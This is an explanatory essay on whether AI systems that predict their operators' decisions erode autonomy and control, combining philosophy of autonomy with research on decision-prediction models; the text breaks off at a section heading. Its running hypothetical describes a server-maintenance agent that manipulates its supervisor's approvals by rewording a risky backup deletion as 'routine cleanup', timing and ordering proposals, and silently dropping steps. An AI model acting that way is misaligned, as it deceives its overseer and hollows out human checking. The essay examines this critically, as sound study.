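# How predictive models of human decisions affect human autonomy and control

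## What does it mean for a machine to model its operator, and what could the operator lose?

A predictive model of human decisions is a program, or part of one, that uses information about a person and a situation to forecast what the person will choose. Video services use such models to guess what a viewer will play next, and shops use them to guess what a customer will buy. An AI system that works under human supervision can also contain one, since a long enough record of a supervisor's decisions lets it forecast the next one. This may well save the supervisor time. Philosophers, interface designers and AI safety researchers have asked whether she also loses something, and the losses they name most often are autonomy and control. Both words have several meanings, and the answer depends a good deal on which one a writer has in mind.

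The *operator* is the person who instructs, supervises or relies on a system and who should have final authority over it. The *operator model* is whatever in the system lets it predict that person's choices or judgements. Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to, also call it a human model. A system has an operator model if its outputs vary with what this particular person tends to accept, even if the model is not a separate component and nobody set out to build one.

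### An agent that has learned what its operator approves

Suppose an engineer maintains a company's servers with the help of an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks largely by itself. The agent proposes a step, such as installing an update or deleting a batch of old backups, and waits for her to approve or reject it. After a year, the log contains several thousand of her decisions, and the agent has learned from them to estimate the probability that she will approve any new step. How accurate such estimates get is an empirical question, but we will assume for now that they are good.

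An agent can forecast an engineer's choice, act on that forecast, or shape the choice. If *s* is a step, *r* is the way the agent presents it (the wording, the place in the queue, the hour of the day), and *p(s, r)* is the estimated probability that the engineer approves, then forecasting means only computing *p*. Acting on the forecast means following a rule that uses *p*, such as carrying out the step without asking if *p* is above 0.95 and dropping it without asking if *p* is below 0.05. Shaping the choice means treating the engineer's approval as a target, by holding the step fixed and looking for the presentation that makes *p* largest. For example, the engineer might approve a step described as "delete 40 backups" at ten in the morning with probability 0.55, but approve the same step with probability 0.9 if it is described as "routine cleanup" and placed eleventh in a queue of twenty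 at the end of the day. An agent shaping the choice would pick the second presentation because approval is more likely.

The same operator model can serve all of these uses, which is one reason people easily conflate them when discussing prediction and autonomy. The uses can also look alike to the engineer, since in each case she sees a sensible proposal and approves it.

### Three accounts of autonomy

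A working definition of autonomy is governing one's choices by one's own reasons rather than by another's will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes autonomy, which concerns whether the desires behind an act are the person's own, from freedom, which concerns the ability to act. A person can also have autonomy in some parts of life and not others. A smoker who cannot quit may be autonomous in general but lack autonomy over cigarettes, and the engineer could likewise run her own life but not govern her approvals. Philosophers disagree about what governing them would require.

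Some accounts focus on how a person regards her own motives. In a 1971 paper, Harry Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their desires. Course notes from Pomona College define his terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, a person's will is the first-order desire that moves her to act, and a second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be her will. Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes the drug but wishes that a different desire had moved him. His willing addict is delighted with the craving, but his will is not free, because he would take the drug whatever he thought about it. Frankfurt nevertheless holds that the willing addict takes the drug "freely and of his own free will."

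Frankfurt was writing about free will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, later writers brought his account into the literature on autonomy. Gerald Dworkin addressed autonomy directly in *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981). He held that a person is autonomous only if she identifies with the influences that motivate her, and does so through a process that meets certain procedural constraints.

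Suppose the engineer approves the deletion because it is ten to six and she wants to empty the queue. If she wishes she had approved it because the step was sound, she is in the unwilling addict's position on a small scale. If she is content to approve things hastily at that hour, Frankfurt would not object. But she may be content because the agent has spent months making quick approvals pleasant and slow ones tedious, in which case it has shaped her attitude to her haste as much as the haste itself. Critics of endorsement accounts have long raised this problem. Manipulation can distort the reflective judgement as well as the desire being judged, and adding a third level of reflection to check the second only starts a regress. Dworkin's procedural constraints seem the right kind of reply, but their success depends on specifying what they are. He later dropped the explicit requirement that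 people identify with their desires and required, among other things, that they be able to ask whether they do. For the engineer, that would mean being able to stop and ask why she approves so much.

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), put more weight on a person's circumstances. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists the conditions he thought necessary as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. The engineer has the mental abilities, but the agent can narrow her options. She always has two buttons, but the agent determines which proposals she sees. If it drops every step it predicts she is unlikely to approve, it will show her only proposals that resemble what she approved before. It would not show her a reorganisation of the backups that she would have refused last year but might welcome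 now.

Philosophers disagree about how wide a range of options autonomy requires. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall argues that the conditions for an adequate set of options are considerably more demanding than people commonly suppose and that, contrary to Raz, some people may need access even to options that are immoral in some respects. Wall is writing about what a society should offer its members, which is very different from server maintenance, but if he is right, withholding options that a person would refuse does not automatically serve her autonomy.

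Raz's condition of independence is relevant to shaping, because an agent can manipulate the engineer without removing either button or any proposal. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy*, a chapter on this part of his book, argues that his account is deeply relational, perhaps more so than other readers have appreciated. It is hard to say where manipulation starts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, there is little agreement on how to tell whether an influence is manipulative, and least of all about nudges, which are subtle, non-coercive influences designed to improve people's choices. The engineer cannot demand that the agent have no influence, because every proposal has to be worded somehow and placed somewhere in the queue.

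Philip Pettit's account differs from both in that a person can lose out before anyone has done anything to her. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) writes that a person suffers domination in a choice to the extent that another agent has the power to interfere in it more or less at will. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it with a different one (by attaching a penalty, for instance), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) gives the example of a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but can shut any of them at his discretion, so anyone who walks through does so with his permission. Pettit calls this "standby" control. It is power over a person's choice, which is different from the operator's control over a system.

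The engineer has formal control, since nothing happens until she approves it, but the agent selects the steps she sees and the words that describe them. Silently dropping a step looks like agenda-setting, which Pettit counts as a way of removing an option, and calling a risky deletion "routine cleanup" misrepresents an option. If nothing checks the agent's power to do these things, the engineer is dominated on Pettit's account, even if the agent has treated her fairly for a year and she is unaware of the domination. Her position would change if a colleague regularly read the full list of candidate steps, including the dropped ones, and could act on what he found, even if the agent's proposals stayed the same.

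Two features of Pettit's account limit how far it applies here. It requires the dominating party to be an agent aware of its power. It is unclear whether software qualifies, but the company that trains and updates it more clearly does. Pettit also treats domination as a serious complaint only when it affects the basic liberties, the choices that matter for flourishing in a given society, such as managing one's own affairs and communicating with others. Deleting backups on an employer's server is hardly one of those choices. An agent that handled the engineer's savings and private letters would be involved in choices much closer to the basic liberties.

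### Control, and the feeling of control

Control is the power to make a system act, change what it is doing, or stop, as one decides. A person can have either control or autonomy without the other. The engineer might have a working stop button but press it because somebody manipulated her into doing so, or she might decide to stop the system entirely on her own and find that the button is disconnected.

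The right to approve decisions does not guarantee control over them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) gives the political example of a president whose army dictates what legislation he must approve. He stays in office and signs the legislation, but has no real power to decide. Philosophers find this case easy to understand because the president and the army are separate decision-makers. The hard puzzles about autonomy arise when both powers belong to the same person. The engineer and her agent resemble the president and his army, but if the agent has helped form her motives, their case raises the hard puzzles too.

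The sense of agency is the feeling of causing one's actions and their effects, and a person can have it without having control. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) surveys the psychology of this feeling as part of a larger argument that systems which do what people intend can still erode people's power. According to the comparator theory, the brain predicts the result of an action and compares the prediction with what the person senses. When the two match, she feels that she did it. In a related theory, apparent mental causation, the comparison is between a conscious intention and the outcome. Some experiments suggest that the feeling can also arise earlier, while a person is still selecting the action.

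The engineer presses the approve button expecting the backups to be deleted, and they are. Her prediction matches the outcome, so on either of the comparison theories she should feel that the deletion was her doing. But the match concerns only the link between pressing the button and the result. Her prediction would match the outcome just as well if the agent had chosen the step, the wording and the hour so that she would press the button.

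The distinction matters for reading the evidence because researchers often blur it. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers from 1990 to 2022 in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Researchers often used "autonomy" and "agency" interchangeably, for things as different as the implicit experience of causing an outcome, material influence over a situation, and the experience that outcomes fit one's values. Few of the papers gave a specific definition. Work on games, social media and entertainment usually dealt with how free or in control people felt, whereas work on ageing and accessibility more often dealt with what people could materially do. A finding that an interface "increases agency" may therefore mean only that people felt more in control, which the engineer could report even if her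 agent's stop button were disconnected.

### The worry as an argument

*Agency engineering*, an online essay addressed to AI safety researchers, puts the worry as a question: if another agent can predict what you are going to do next, do you still have agency? Set out in steps, the argument for answering no runs like this:

1. The system can forecast the operator's choices.
2. Whoever can forecast a person's choices can arrange how they come out.
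3. An operator whose choices someone else arranges is not in control.
4. So the operator is not in control.

Premise 1 can be tested by measurement. The argument depends more on premise 2, which is easier to doubt. If the agent has always presented its steps in one format, the engineer's record doesn't show how she would respond to another. The agent could forecast her answers very well and still be unable to tell from that record what would turn a rejection into an approval. *Agency engineering* itself notes that Thomas Aquinas thought human freedom was compatible with an all-knowing God. In the essay's reading, he thought so mostly because this God had no interest in interfering. A commenter on the essay adds that a powerful AI could manipulate people in many ways that don't depend on prediction.

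The argument also has a logical gap, because premises 1 and 2 establish only that the system *can* arrange the operator's choices, while premise 3 is about an operator whose choices someone *does* arrange. The gap is serious for Frankfurt, since an agent that could shape the engineer's motives but never does leaves them unchanged. Raz's conditions also seem to require that someone actually narrow her options or manipulate her. For Pettit, the unchecked ability is already the loss, so an argument built on his account needs no evidence that any shaping took place, though its conclusion would be about autonomy.

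Premise 3 also has a problem, because "control" is ambiguous. An engineer whose approvals the agent steers may still be able to halt the agent whenever she decides to. She has then kept control in the strict sense, but that control is less useful to her because the agent influences how she decides to use it.

The numbered argument also describes only one way in which the loss could happen. There are at least six candidates:

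- Predictability itself: the engineer's approvals might be less free simply because someone can forecast them, even if nobody ever uses the forecast.
- Belief in prediction: she might choose differently once she learns that the agent has a forecast of her answer.
- Steering: the agent might choose what she sees so that she makes the choice it aims at.
- Replacement of the choice: the agent might forecast a yes and go ahead without asking.
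- Dependence: after some years she might no longer be able to run the servers without the agent, or to tell when it has gone wrong.
- Weakened checking: her approval is supposed to test the agent's work, and the agent has learned what gets approved.

Only steering fits the argument as stated. Any harm from predictability or belief in prediction would occur even if nobody arranged anything, and replacement leaves no choice to arrange. Dependence and weakened checking could gradually reduce the operator's control over the course of thousands of decisions without fixing the outcome of any one of them. So most of the listed losses could occur even if premise 2 were false.

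## How well can machines predict what a person will decide?

The argument that prediction takes away an operator's control assumes that a system can forecast her choices. Psychologists have tested a similar assumption on a large scale, but their participants were choosing between imaginary slot machines or deciding which trees to plant, not approving changes to a server. The best-known model from this work is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built by training an existing language model on records of psychology experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes the work.

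### Training a language model on people's choices

A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. Fine-tuning means continuing its training on a narrower collection of text. Binz and colleagues made their collection, Psych-101, by rewriting the data from 160 experiments in plain English. It contains 10.7 million choices by just over 60,000 people. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, including the instructions, what appeared on each trial, which key the participant pressed and what happened next. In one experiment, people learned which trees grow best in two gardens. A typical entry gives a tree's leafiness and branchiness, then records that the participant pressed J to reject it and that planting it would have earned 50 points.

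Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each participant response, training compared the model's probabilities with the key the person pressed, then changed the model to make that key more probable. The researchers ignored the model's errors on all other tokens so that it would learn to predict choices rather than write instructions.

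They also left the original parameters alone and trained a small addition to each layer, called a low-rank adapter. If **X** is the input to a layer and **W** its original table of parameters, the adapted layer computes

**Y** = **XW** + α**XL**₁**L**₂

where α sets the strength of the adapter, and **L**₁ and **L**₂ are two thin tables joined along a short side of length *r*, the rank. Centaur used a rank of 8. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, **W** holds about 67 million numbers and the two thin tables together hold about 131,000. The adapters added 0.15% to the size of the whole model, and training took about five days on one graphics processor.

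In their main test, Binz and colleagues trained a model on data from 90% of the participants and used it to forecast the choices of the other 10%. Each forecast could draw on everything the person had done earlier in the session.

### Reading the score

Researchers usually score such forecasts by negative log-likelihood. If the model gave probability *p* to the choice a participant made, the score for that choice is −ln *p*, measured in nats. The model's overall score is the average over many choices. Lower scores are better, and a forecast that gave the actual choice a probability of 1 would score 0. A forecast that gave each of two options a probability of 0.5 would score ln 2, or about 0.69.

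Raising *e* to minus the score converts an average score back into a probability. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) reproduced Centaur, and their version scored 0.524 over 38 tasks. Since *e*^−0.524 is about 0.59, the model typically gave a probability of 0.59 to the choice the person actually made. This is a geometric mean, not the share of choices the model predicted correctly. A model that gave 0.9 to one actual choice and 0.39 to the next would score about the same.

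The number of options also varies by task. A score of 0.59 is a modest improvement on guessing between two options but a large one with eight, where guessing would give each option only 0.125. The score also depends on how lopsided people's choices are. If the engineer from the earlier example approves 90% of what her agent proposes, an agent that forecast "90% yes" for every step, without looking at the step or having any insight into the engineer, would score 0.33 nats, which is better than Centaur's score.

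Binz and colleagues reported a score of 0.44 for Centaur. They averaged over individual responses rather than tasks, which may explain some of the difference from Oh and Gobet's figure. They compared Centaur with the same Llama model before fine-tuning and with specialised models, which are formulas psychologists developed, each for one kind of task. They also tested Centaur on experiments outside the training data. The table gives scores in nats, with the typical probability in brackets.

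| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 (0.64) | 0.58 (0.56) | 0.56 (0.57) |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 (0.60) | 0.63 (0.53) | 0.61 (0.54) |
| Slot-machine task with three options | 0.42 (0.66) | 0.62 (0.54) | 0.98 (0.38) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (0.19) | 1.92 (0.15) | none |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. The comparison somewhat favoured Centaur, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Binz and colleagues fitted one set of each specialised model's parameters to all the participants in an experiment, whereas psychologists typically fit these models to each person. In the three-option task, the specialised model used parameters from a two-option task and did little better than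 chance.

### Small models and the noise ceiling

Oh and Gobet fine-tuned fourteen models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101 and found that fine-tuning improved predictions roughly ten times as much as increasing model size. Fine-tuning improved a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters from 0.731 to 0.528 nats, and moving up to a fine-tuned Qwen model with 14 billion gained only another 0.019. The smallest model that matched their Centaur reproduction had 3 billion parameters with a rank-8 adapter and 0.6 billion with a rank-32 adapter. A Llama model with 1 billion also matched it at rank 64. Models this small can run on an ordinary laptop, whereas few organisations could cheaply run one with 70 billion parameters.

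At one fixed rank, eight of their models scored between 0.509 and 0.537, which suggests that something other than size limited their scores. The limit may be the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given that human responses are partly random. Someone who faces the same gamble twice, for example, may choose differently the second time. Oh and Gobet propose using fine-tuned models to estimate this ceiling, because the gap between it and a psychological theory's score shows how much predictable behaviour the theory misses.

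In an experiment described by Binz and colleagues, people chose between two products, each with good or bad ratings from four experts of differing reliability. A language model generated the explanation that people count the good ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break ties. Centaur predicted the choices much better than this rule did, so the researchers looked at the cases where the two differed most. They found that people had sided with a reliable expert even though the other product had more good ratings. A formula that combined both considerations then predicted the choices about as well as Centaur.

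The ceiling is only an estimate. Oh and Gobet acknowledge that it may come from the training method rather than from randomness in people. Choices can also look random because the model lacks information. A transcript, for example, leaves out a participant's mood and her brain activity, from which other researchers have tried to decode choices.

The largest model in each family again did best on unfamiliar tasks. On eighteen experiments from a newer collection, Psych-201, the same eight models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033 nats. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned. A small model trained on the engineer's log could therefore forecast her response to routine updates quite well but have little advantage when a new kind of step came up.

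### Assistants, and facts about the person

Most people who use a language model use one that has gone through post-training, the stage that turns a "base" model into an assistant. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) built Psych-201, a dataset of nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants, and used it to compare post-trained models with their base versions. The post-trained models were worse at predicting people's responses in almost every comparison. The average drop was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason.

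These effects are small, but the gap has grown from 0.02 in the Qwen2 generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving. It was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that people reason with rules of thumb and make characteristic mistakes, and that training a model to give correct answers may overwrite what it had learned about those mistakes. Other kinds of further training can improve forecasts. Centaur, a further-trained Llama, forecast people's behavior in new tasks better than its base model by 0.28 standard deviations. A company that wanted to forecast its users could train a separate model for the purpose and leave its assistant as it is.

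Binz and colleagues also used Psych-201 to test a simple "digital twin", a model meant to stand in for one particular person. Before each transcript, they put a short mock interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results, where available. This barely changed the forecasts of that person's choices. The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations across models, and it stayed small in developmental studies, where age is known to matter.

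Each transcript already contained the person's earlier choices in the session, which may be why a few facts about the person added so little. The result counts against twins made from a demographic profile, but it doesn't show how well a twin made from a long record of someone's behaviour would do. Neither Psych-101 nor Psych-201 can fully answer that question because, as Oh and Gobet note, each participant appears in only one experiment. This means nobody can use these data to train a model on a person's choices in one task and test it on her choices in another.

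### Does the forecast depend on the decision?

A model can forecast a choice without using any information about the options. If people tend to press the same key several times in a row, predicting the last key again will often be right. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns like this. In their tests, Centaur beat specialised models even when it was given no information about the task, and on other tasks it did worse than those models when the choice history was removed.

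Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur does best and replaced the instructions with an instruction to always answer J. They reasoned that a model that understood instructions would then always answer J. Centaur kept predicting the human choices, and did so better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When they gave it only the list of past choices, it still beat the specialised models on two of the four. It did best with the complete prompt, so it was making some use of the rest of the prompt.

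Centaur's failure to follow the instruction in the always-answer-J test is weaker evidence against its predictive ability than it seems. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) describes Centaur as predicting how a story about someone in an experiment continues from its opening, without taking part in the experiment. If a character in such a story is told to press J every time but presses I on half the trials, a sensible reader would stop expecting J every time. A good forecaster should likewise disregard the instruction, whatever that implies about Centaur as a model of the mind.

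The test that removes everything except past choices is harder to answer, and Oh and Gobet extended it to 27 experiments with eight of their own fine-tuned models. They removed information in stages and measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing survived:

*R* = (ln *k* − score after removal) / (ln *k* − score with the full prompt)

*k* is the number of options, so *R* is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than chance. Without the instructions, *R* was 0.84. When they kept the layout of each trial but replaced its content with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", *R* fell to −0.12. With only the choice history, it was −0.26. They found that history alone works on the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined, but not on average across the 27 tasks.

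These results make it unlikely that shortcuts explain most of the accuracy, at least in Oh and Gobet's models, though they probably overstate the case a little. A model that only lacked information could spread its probability evenly and score an *R* of 0. To score lower, it has to give the wrong option more probability, which suggests that the vague prompts, which were unlike anything in its training, also disrupted its predictions.

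A second test avoids that problem by shuffling the order of earlier trials. Shuffling hardly changed the fine-tuned models' forecasts in a task where people judged which of three objects was the odd one out, and each trial was independent of the others. It did change the forecasts in a task where people chose between money now and money later, and each offer depended on the person's previous answer. If the models followed sequences regardless of the task, shuffling would have changed their forecasts in both.

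The dispute bears on the difference between predicting an operator's answer and knowing how to change it. Oh and Gobet's models do respond to what the participant saw and was told. A model would need to do this to steer someone, but this doesn't come close to showing that a model could steer anyone.

### One step ahead, or a whole session

In all the scores so far, the model forecasts one choice at a time and is given the person's actual choice before forecasting the next. Namazova and colleagues asked what happens when the model's own choices go back into the prompt instead. They illustrate the difference with two slot machines, one of which pays out more often until the odds reverse halfway through. A rule of repeating the last choice forecasts most of a person's choices correctly and misses mainly when she switches machines, but it may never switch if it plays by itself.

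Centaur had some of the same trouble. In a reversal task of this type, it forecast choices better than the Llama model, but when it made its own choices it adapted more weakly to the reversal, and in some runs it never adapted. The choices it forecast came from a learning formula, not from people, so this is indirect evidence about human behaviour. Namazova and colleagues used human data for a task in which people explore unfamiliar machines more when they have more turns left. Centaur forecast these choices about as well as the specialised model, but when it played on its own, it didn't explore more when it had more turns left.

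The original Centaur paper reports the opposite for the same kind of task. When Centaur played on its own, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored to a similar degree. Centaur and people could reach similar totals through different sequences of choices, but the claims about exploration are hard to reconcile. It is therefore safer for the engineer to treat an accurate forecast of her next approval as weak evidence that an agent could simulate a week of her decisions without checking with her.

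Critics of Centaur have mostly questioned whether it explains the mind. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mechanism by which people choose. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, found that other language models could fit people's choices in one well-known learning task about as closely as Centaur, given a description of the task but no training on it. These objections matter to psychology but less to an operator, because a system can act on an accurate forecast even if nobody understands why it is accurate.

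Orr and colleagues also raise a more practical difficulty. The original participants often saw pictures or worked under time pressure, but Centaur gets a written version of the experiment that researchers prepared by hand and never gave to people. Outside the laboratory, nobody writes up a person's day like this, so a system that forecasts everyday behaviour has to produce its own transcript.

### A month of phone use

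In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) built LongNAP, a system that predicts a person's next actions from their recent ones. They used 1.9 million screenshots from the phones of 20 people over four weeks in 2021, covering about 1,800 hours of use. A model that handles both images and text described what each person was doing, producing about 360,000 short descriptions of actions that each lasted about 15 seconds. LongNAP receives the last 16 actions and predicts the next eight, which cover roughly two minutes.

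LongNAP predicts what a person will do next in two stages. If a researcher has just opened some reviews of her paper, LongNAP first writes a note about what might be going on and uses it to search its earlier notes about her. Those might record that she puts off writing and prefers to message co-authors on Slack. It then uses what it finds to revise its guess and make a forecast, for example that she will look at her experiment results and message her co-authors. During training, LongNAP produces several candidate forecasts for each moment. Another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, scores them against what the person did next, and training makes LongNAP more likely to produce notes and forecasts like those that scored well. Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate LongNAP for each person on two weeks of data, used the third week for validation and tested it on the fourth.

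Gemini rates each forecast from 0 to 1 for similarity to what actually happened. The 17.1% figure is the share of single forecasts that scored at least 0.5, a score at which the actions broadly match but details or order may be wrong. In one example that scored 0.6, LongNAP predicted that a user would adjust a slider on a chart of experiment results, but he scrolled through the charts and then switched to a different program. The 26% figure covers only the tenth of cases in which LongNAP was most confident. Shaikh and colleagues measured confidence by drawing 20 forecasts for the same moment and checking how much they agreed.

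Those numbers are low, but a person might do thousands of things next on a phone, and there is no easy baseline like a coin flip. LongNAP's average rating was 0.38, compared with 0.27 for Gemini given relevant excerpts from the person's history. Ordinary fine-tuning, which worked well for Centaur, reached only 0.21. These ratings call for some caution because the same judge supplied both the training signal and the test scores. Two of the researchers also compared forecasts by hand and preferred LongNAP's in 79% of its pairings. The researchers suspect their results are a lower bound because their budget ran out before the models stopped improving.

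Training a model on a person's own data made its predictions about that person much better. When Shaikh and colleagues trained one LongNAP on ten people and tested it on five others, the average rating was about 0.26. Models trained on those five people's own data averaged 0.38. The shared model could still search each new person's history, so the difference comes from training on the person. In Psych-201, by contrast, knowing someone's age and nationality barely improved predictions, although the tasks and measures are too different for a direct comparison.

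Some people were easier to forecast than others, with average ratings ranging from 0.30 to 0.46. One of the two most predictable people used the phone almost exclusively to fill in online surveys. Even without training on this person, Gemini scored 0.40.

Some systems describe the user instead of forecasting what she will do. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents software that monitors a person's screen and writes statements about her, each with a level of confidence. If a wedding invitation appears, the software might record with high confidence that she is invited to a friend's wedding, and with lower confidence that she needs to rent a suit. It revises these statements as more evidence comes in, and other programs can consult them.

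In a test on 18 people's email, participants judged about 76% of the statements accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence. Five people then used an assistant based on the software for five days, and two of them asked to keep it. None of this measures how well the statements forecast choices. A person's need for a suit by June is much more specific information than her age, so it might help a good deal in predicting her choice, but she could still rent a suit, buy one or decide not to go to the event.

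### Crowds, habits and hard decisions

A forecast can be accurate for a group but often wrong about its individual members. Suppose 1,000 people each choose option A with probability 0.6, independently. A forecaster who knows only this will predict 600 choices of A and usually be within about 30 of the true number. The best forecast for any one person is A, which will be wrong four times in ten. This may be why giving models invented personas could reproduce the answers of whole populations in earlier work, as Binz and colleagues note in their study of post-training, but did not help predict individuals' answers in their own test.

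Forecasting one person's habits depends on repetition. The survey-taker in the LongNAP study was predictable because the same situation came up many times a day and the record showed what usually followed. A model could use the engineer's log to forecast her choices about weekly updates in the same way, probably more accurately than LongNAP did, because she has only two buttons to choose from.

Models may predict her hard decisions less accurately. If a proposed step is unlike anything in the log, a model has no close precedent to learn from, and Oh and Gobet's models were not as uniformly accurate on unfamiliar tasks. If the reasons for and against the step are nearly balanced, something too small to appear in any log may tip her choice. Neither the experiments in Psych-101 nor two-minute stretches of phone use test decisions like whether to move a company's servers to a new supplier.

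An average score can hide this weakness. If 95 of every 100 steps are routine, the agent might give a probability of 0.98 to what the engineer decides on those steps, but do no better than 0.5 on the other five. Its average score would be about 0.05 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.95. The agent would seem to predict her decisions almost perfectly while guessing on the five steps where her judgement was most needed.

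The model might at least be able to identify those steps. LongNAP was right more often when its forecasts agreed with one another. Centaur's uncertainty also tracks how long people take to respond, more closely than that of the Llama model or the specialised models, which suggests that its predictions are less certain for choices people find difficult. But a model can also make a confident prediction that is wrong, particularly when a situation resembles the routine cases in its record but differs in one respect that matters to the person deciding.

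## Does being predictable make a choice less free?

Suppose that the agent's forecasts of the engineer's approvals were always right, and that it did nothing with them except save them to a file. Some people would still feel that her approvals were less free than she thought. Medieval theologians had a similar worry about God: if he already knows what a person will do tomorrow, it seems that she cannot do anything else. Their argument is easy to restate for the engineer:

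1. Yesterday the agent forecast that she would approve today's step.
2. The forecast cannot be wrong.
3. Nothing she does today can change the fact that the agent made the forecast.
4. So she cannot do anything today but approve.
5. A person acts freely only if she could have done something else.
6. So she will not approve freely.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004) gives a longer version, in which God believed yesterday that you will answer the telephone at nine tomorrow morning. Philosophers broadly agree that this argument, or something close to it, is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find a false premise.

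### Knowledge that could have been wrong

When the forecaster is a machine, the obvious premise to reject is that its forecast cannot be wrong. A forecaster can be right every time without being infallible. The encyclopedia's example is someone who believes, on strong evidence, that classes at her university will begin on a certain date. If they do, she knew it in advance, but she could have been wrong, so her knowledge did not determine the date. The same is true of the agent's forecasts, even if its file contains ten thousand correct ones. If the engineer rejected the next step, the agent would have made its first mistake.

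Infallible belief is harder to reconcile with free choice, but Thomas Aquinas argued in the thirteenth century that even God's knowledge leaves human choices free. Part of his answer is that people confuse two claims. In *Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of one of his major works, he gives the example that, necessarily, if someone sees Socrates sitting, then Socrates is sitting. It doesn't follow that Socrates sits by necessity, since he could have stayed on his feet. Likewise, it is necessarily true that if God knows the engineer will approve, she will approve, but it doesn't follow that she approves by necessity.

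This doesn't refute the numbered argument, which adds that no one can now change what God knew in the past. That gives □*K*, which together with □(*K* → *A*) does yield □*A*. In *Question Two* of his disputed questions on truth, Aquinas rejects several earlier answers to this objection and concedes that "this is known by God" is absolutely necessary. He answers that God, strictly speaking, does not know things *beforehand*, because God is outside time and sees every event as present. In *Whether the knowledge of God is of future contingent things?*, he compares this to a road where a man walking along it does not see the people coming after him, but someone looking down from a height sees all the travellers at once. Seeing the travellers from above doesn't force them to take the road.

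Critics have long doubted that the idea of a timeless knower makes sense. Even if it does, this defence doesn't apply to a machine, because the agent made its forecast on a particular day from a log of earlier days. Aquinas held that whoever knows such an event only through its causes has merely "conjectural knowledge" of it, which fairly describes a probability computed from a log. Because a conjecture can be wrong, the agent's forecast doesn't need his defence.

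Aquinas's answer also doesn't depend on God leaving people alone. He argues in the same *Question Two* that God's knowledge causes things, but only through God's will and through nearer causes, which can fail. He says that knowledge alone produces no effect. The same seems true of the agent's file, which changes nothing on the servers until a program acts on its contents.

### A friend's forecast

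A weaker argument holds that a choice is hardly a choice if someone can forecast it very reliably, even if not infallibly. List (2024) answers with an example from his own life in *Can AI systems have free will?*. He dislikes alcoholic drinks, so he always orders a non-alcoholic one at restaurants. His friends know his preferences and can forecast the order, but he still makes a genuine choice.

List's friends predict his choices correctly because they know his reasons. If his tastes changed without their noticing, their predictions would start to fail. If autonomy means governing one's choices by one's own reasons, we would expect an autonomous person to be predictable in this way. Someone whose closest friends could never predict her choices might be freer than List, but she might also just be erratic.

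The example doesn't show that all predictable choices are free. A heavy smoker's friends could equally predict that he will light a cigarette after dinner. To tell such cases apart, List proposes three conditions for free will: the person acts on beliefs and goals, has alternatives to choose from, and controls what she does. He tests control with two questions. Would she have done something else without her intention? Would she have acted the same way in slightly different circumstances if she had kept it?

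Asking what a person would have done if her judgement had been different can distinguish between choices that are equally predictable. In the mornings, the engineer reads each step and approves it only if she thinks it is sound. The agent has learned which steps she finds sound, and forecasts her answers correctly 95% of the time. At ten to six she approves almost everything without reading it, and the agent's forecasts are just as accurate. She would have rejected a morning step if she had judged it unsound, but at ten to six her judgement makes almost no difference to her answer. The agent's accuracy therefore doesn't show which approvals she governed by her own reasons.

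Perfect forecasts would be some evidence that the engineer's choices are determined, meaning fixed in advance by earlier events and the laws of nature. A philosopher who thinks that freedom requires an open future may object that she is therefore not free. But then determinism would be what took away her freedom, even if nobody had ever built the agent. In a survey that List cites, almost 60% of philosophers described themselves as compatibilists, who hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. List thinks that the exact state of a person's brain may allow only one next step, while a description of her as a person with beliefs and aims leaves more than one option open. Someone who wants the future itself to be open will probably think this changes the subject.

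### Showing someone the forecast

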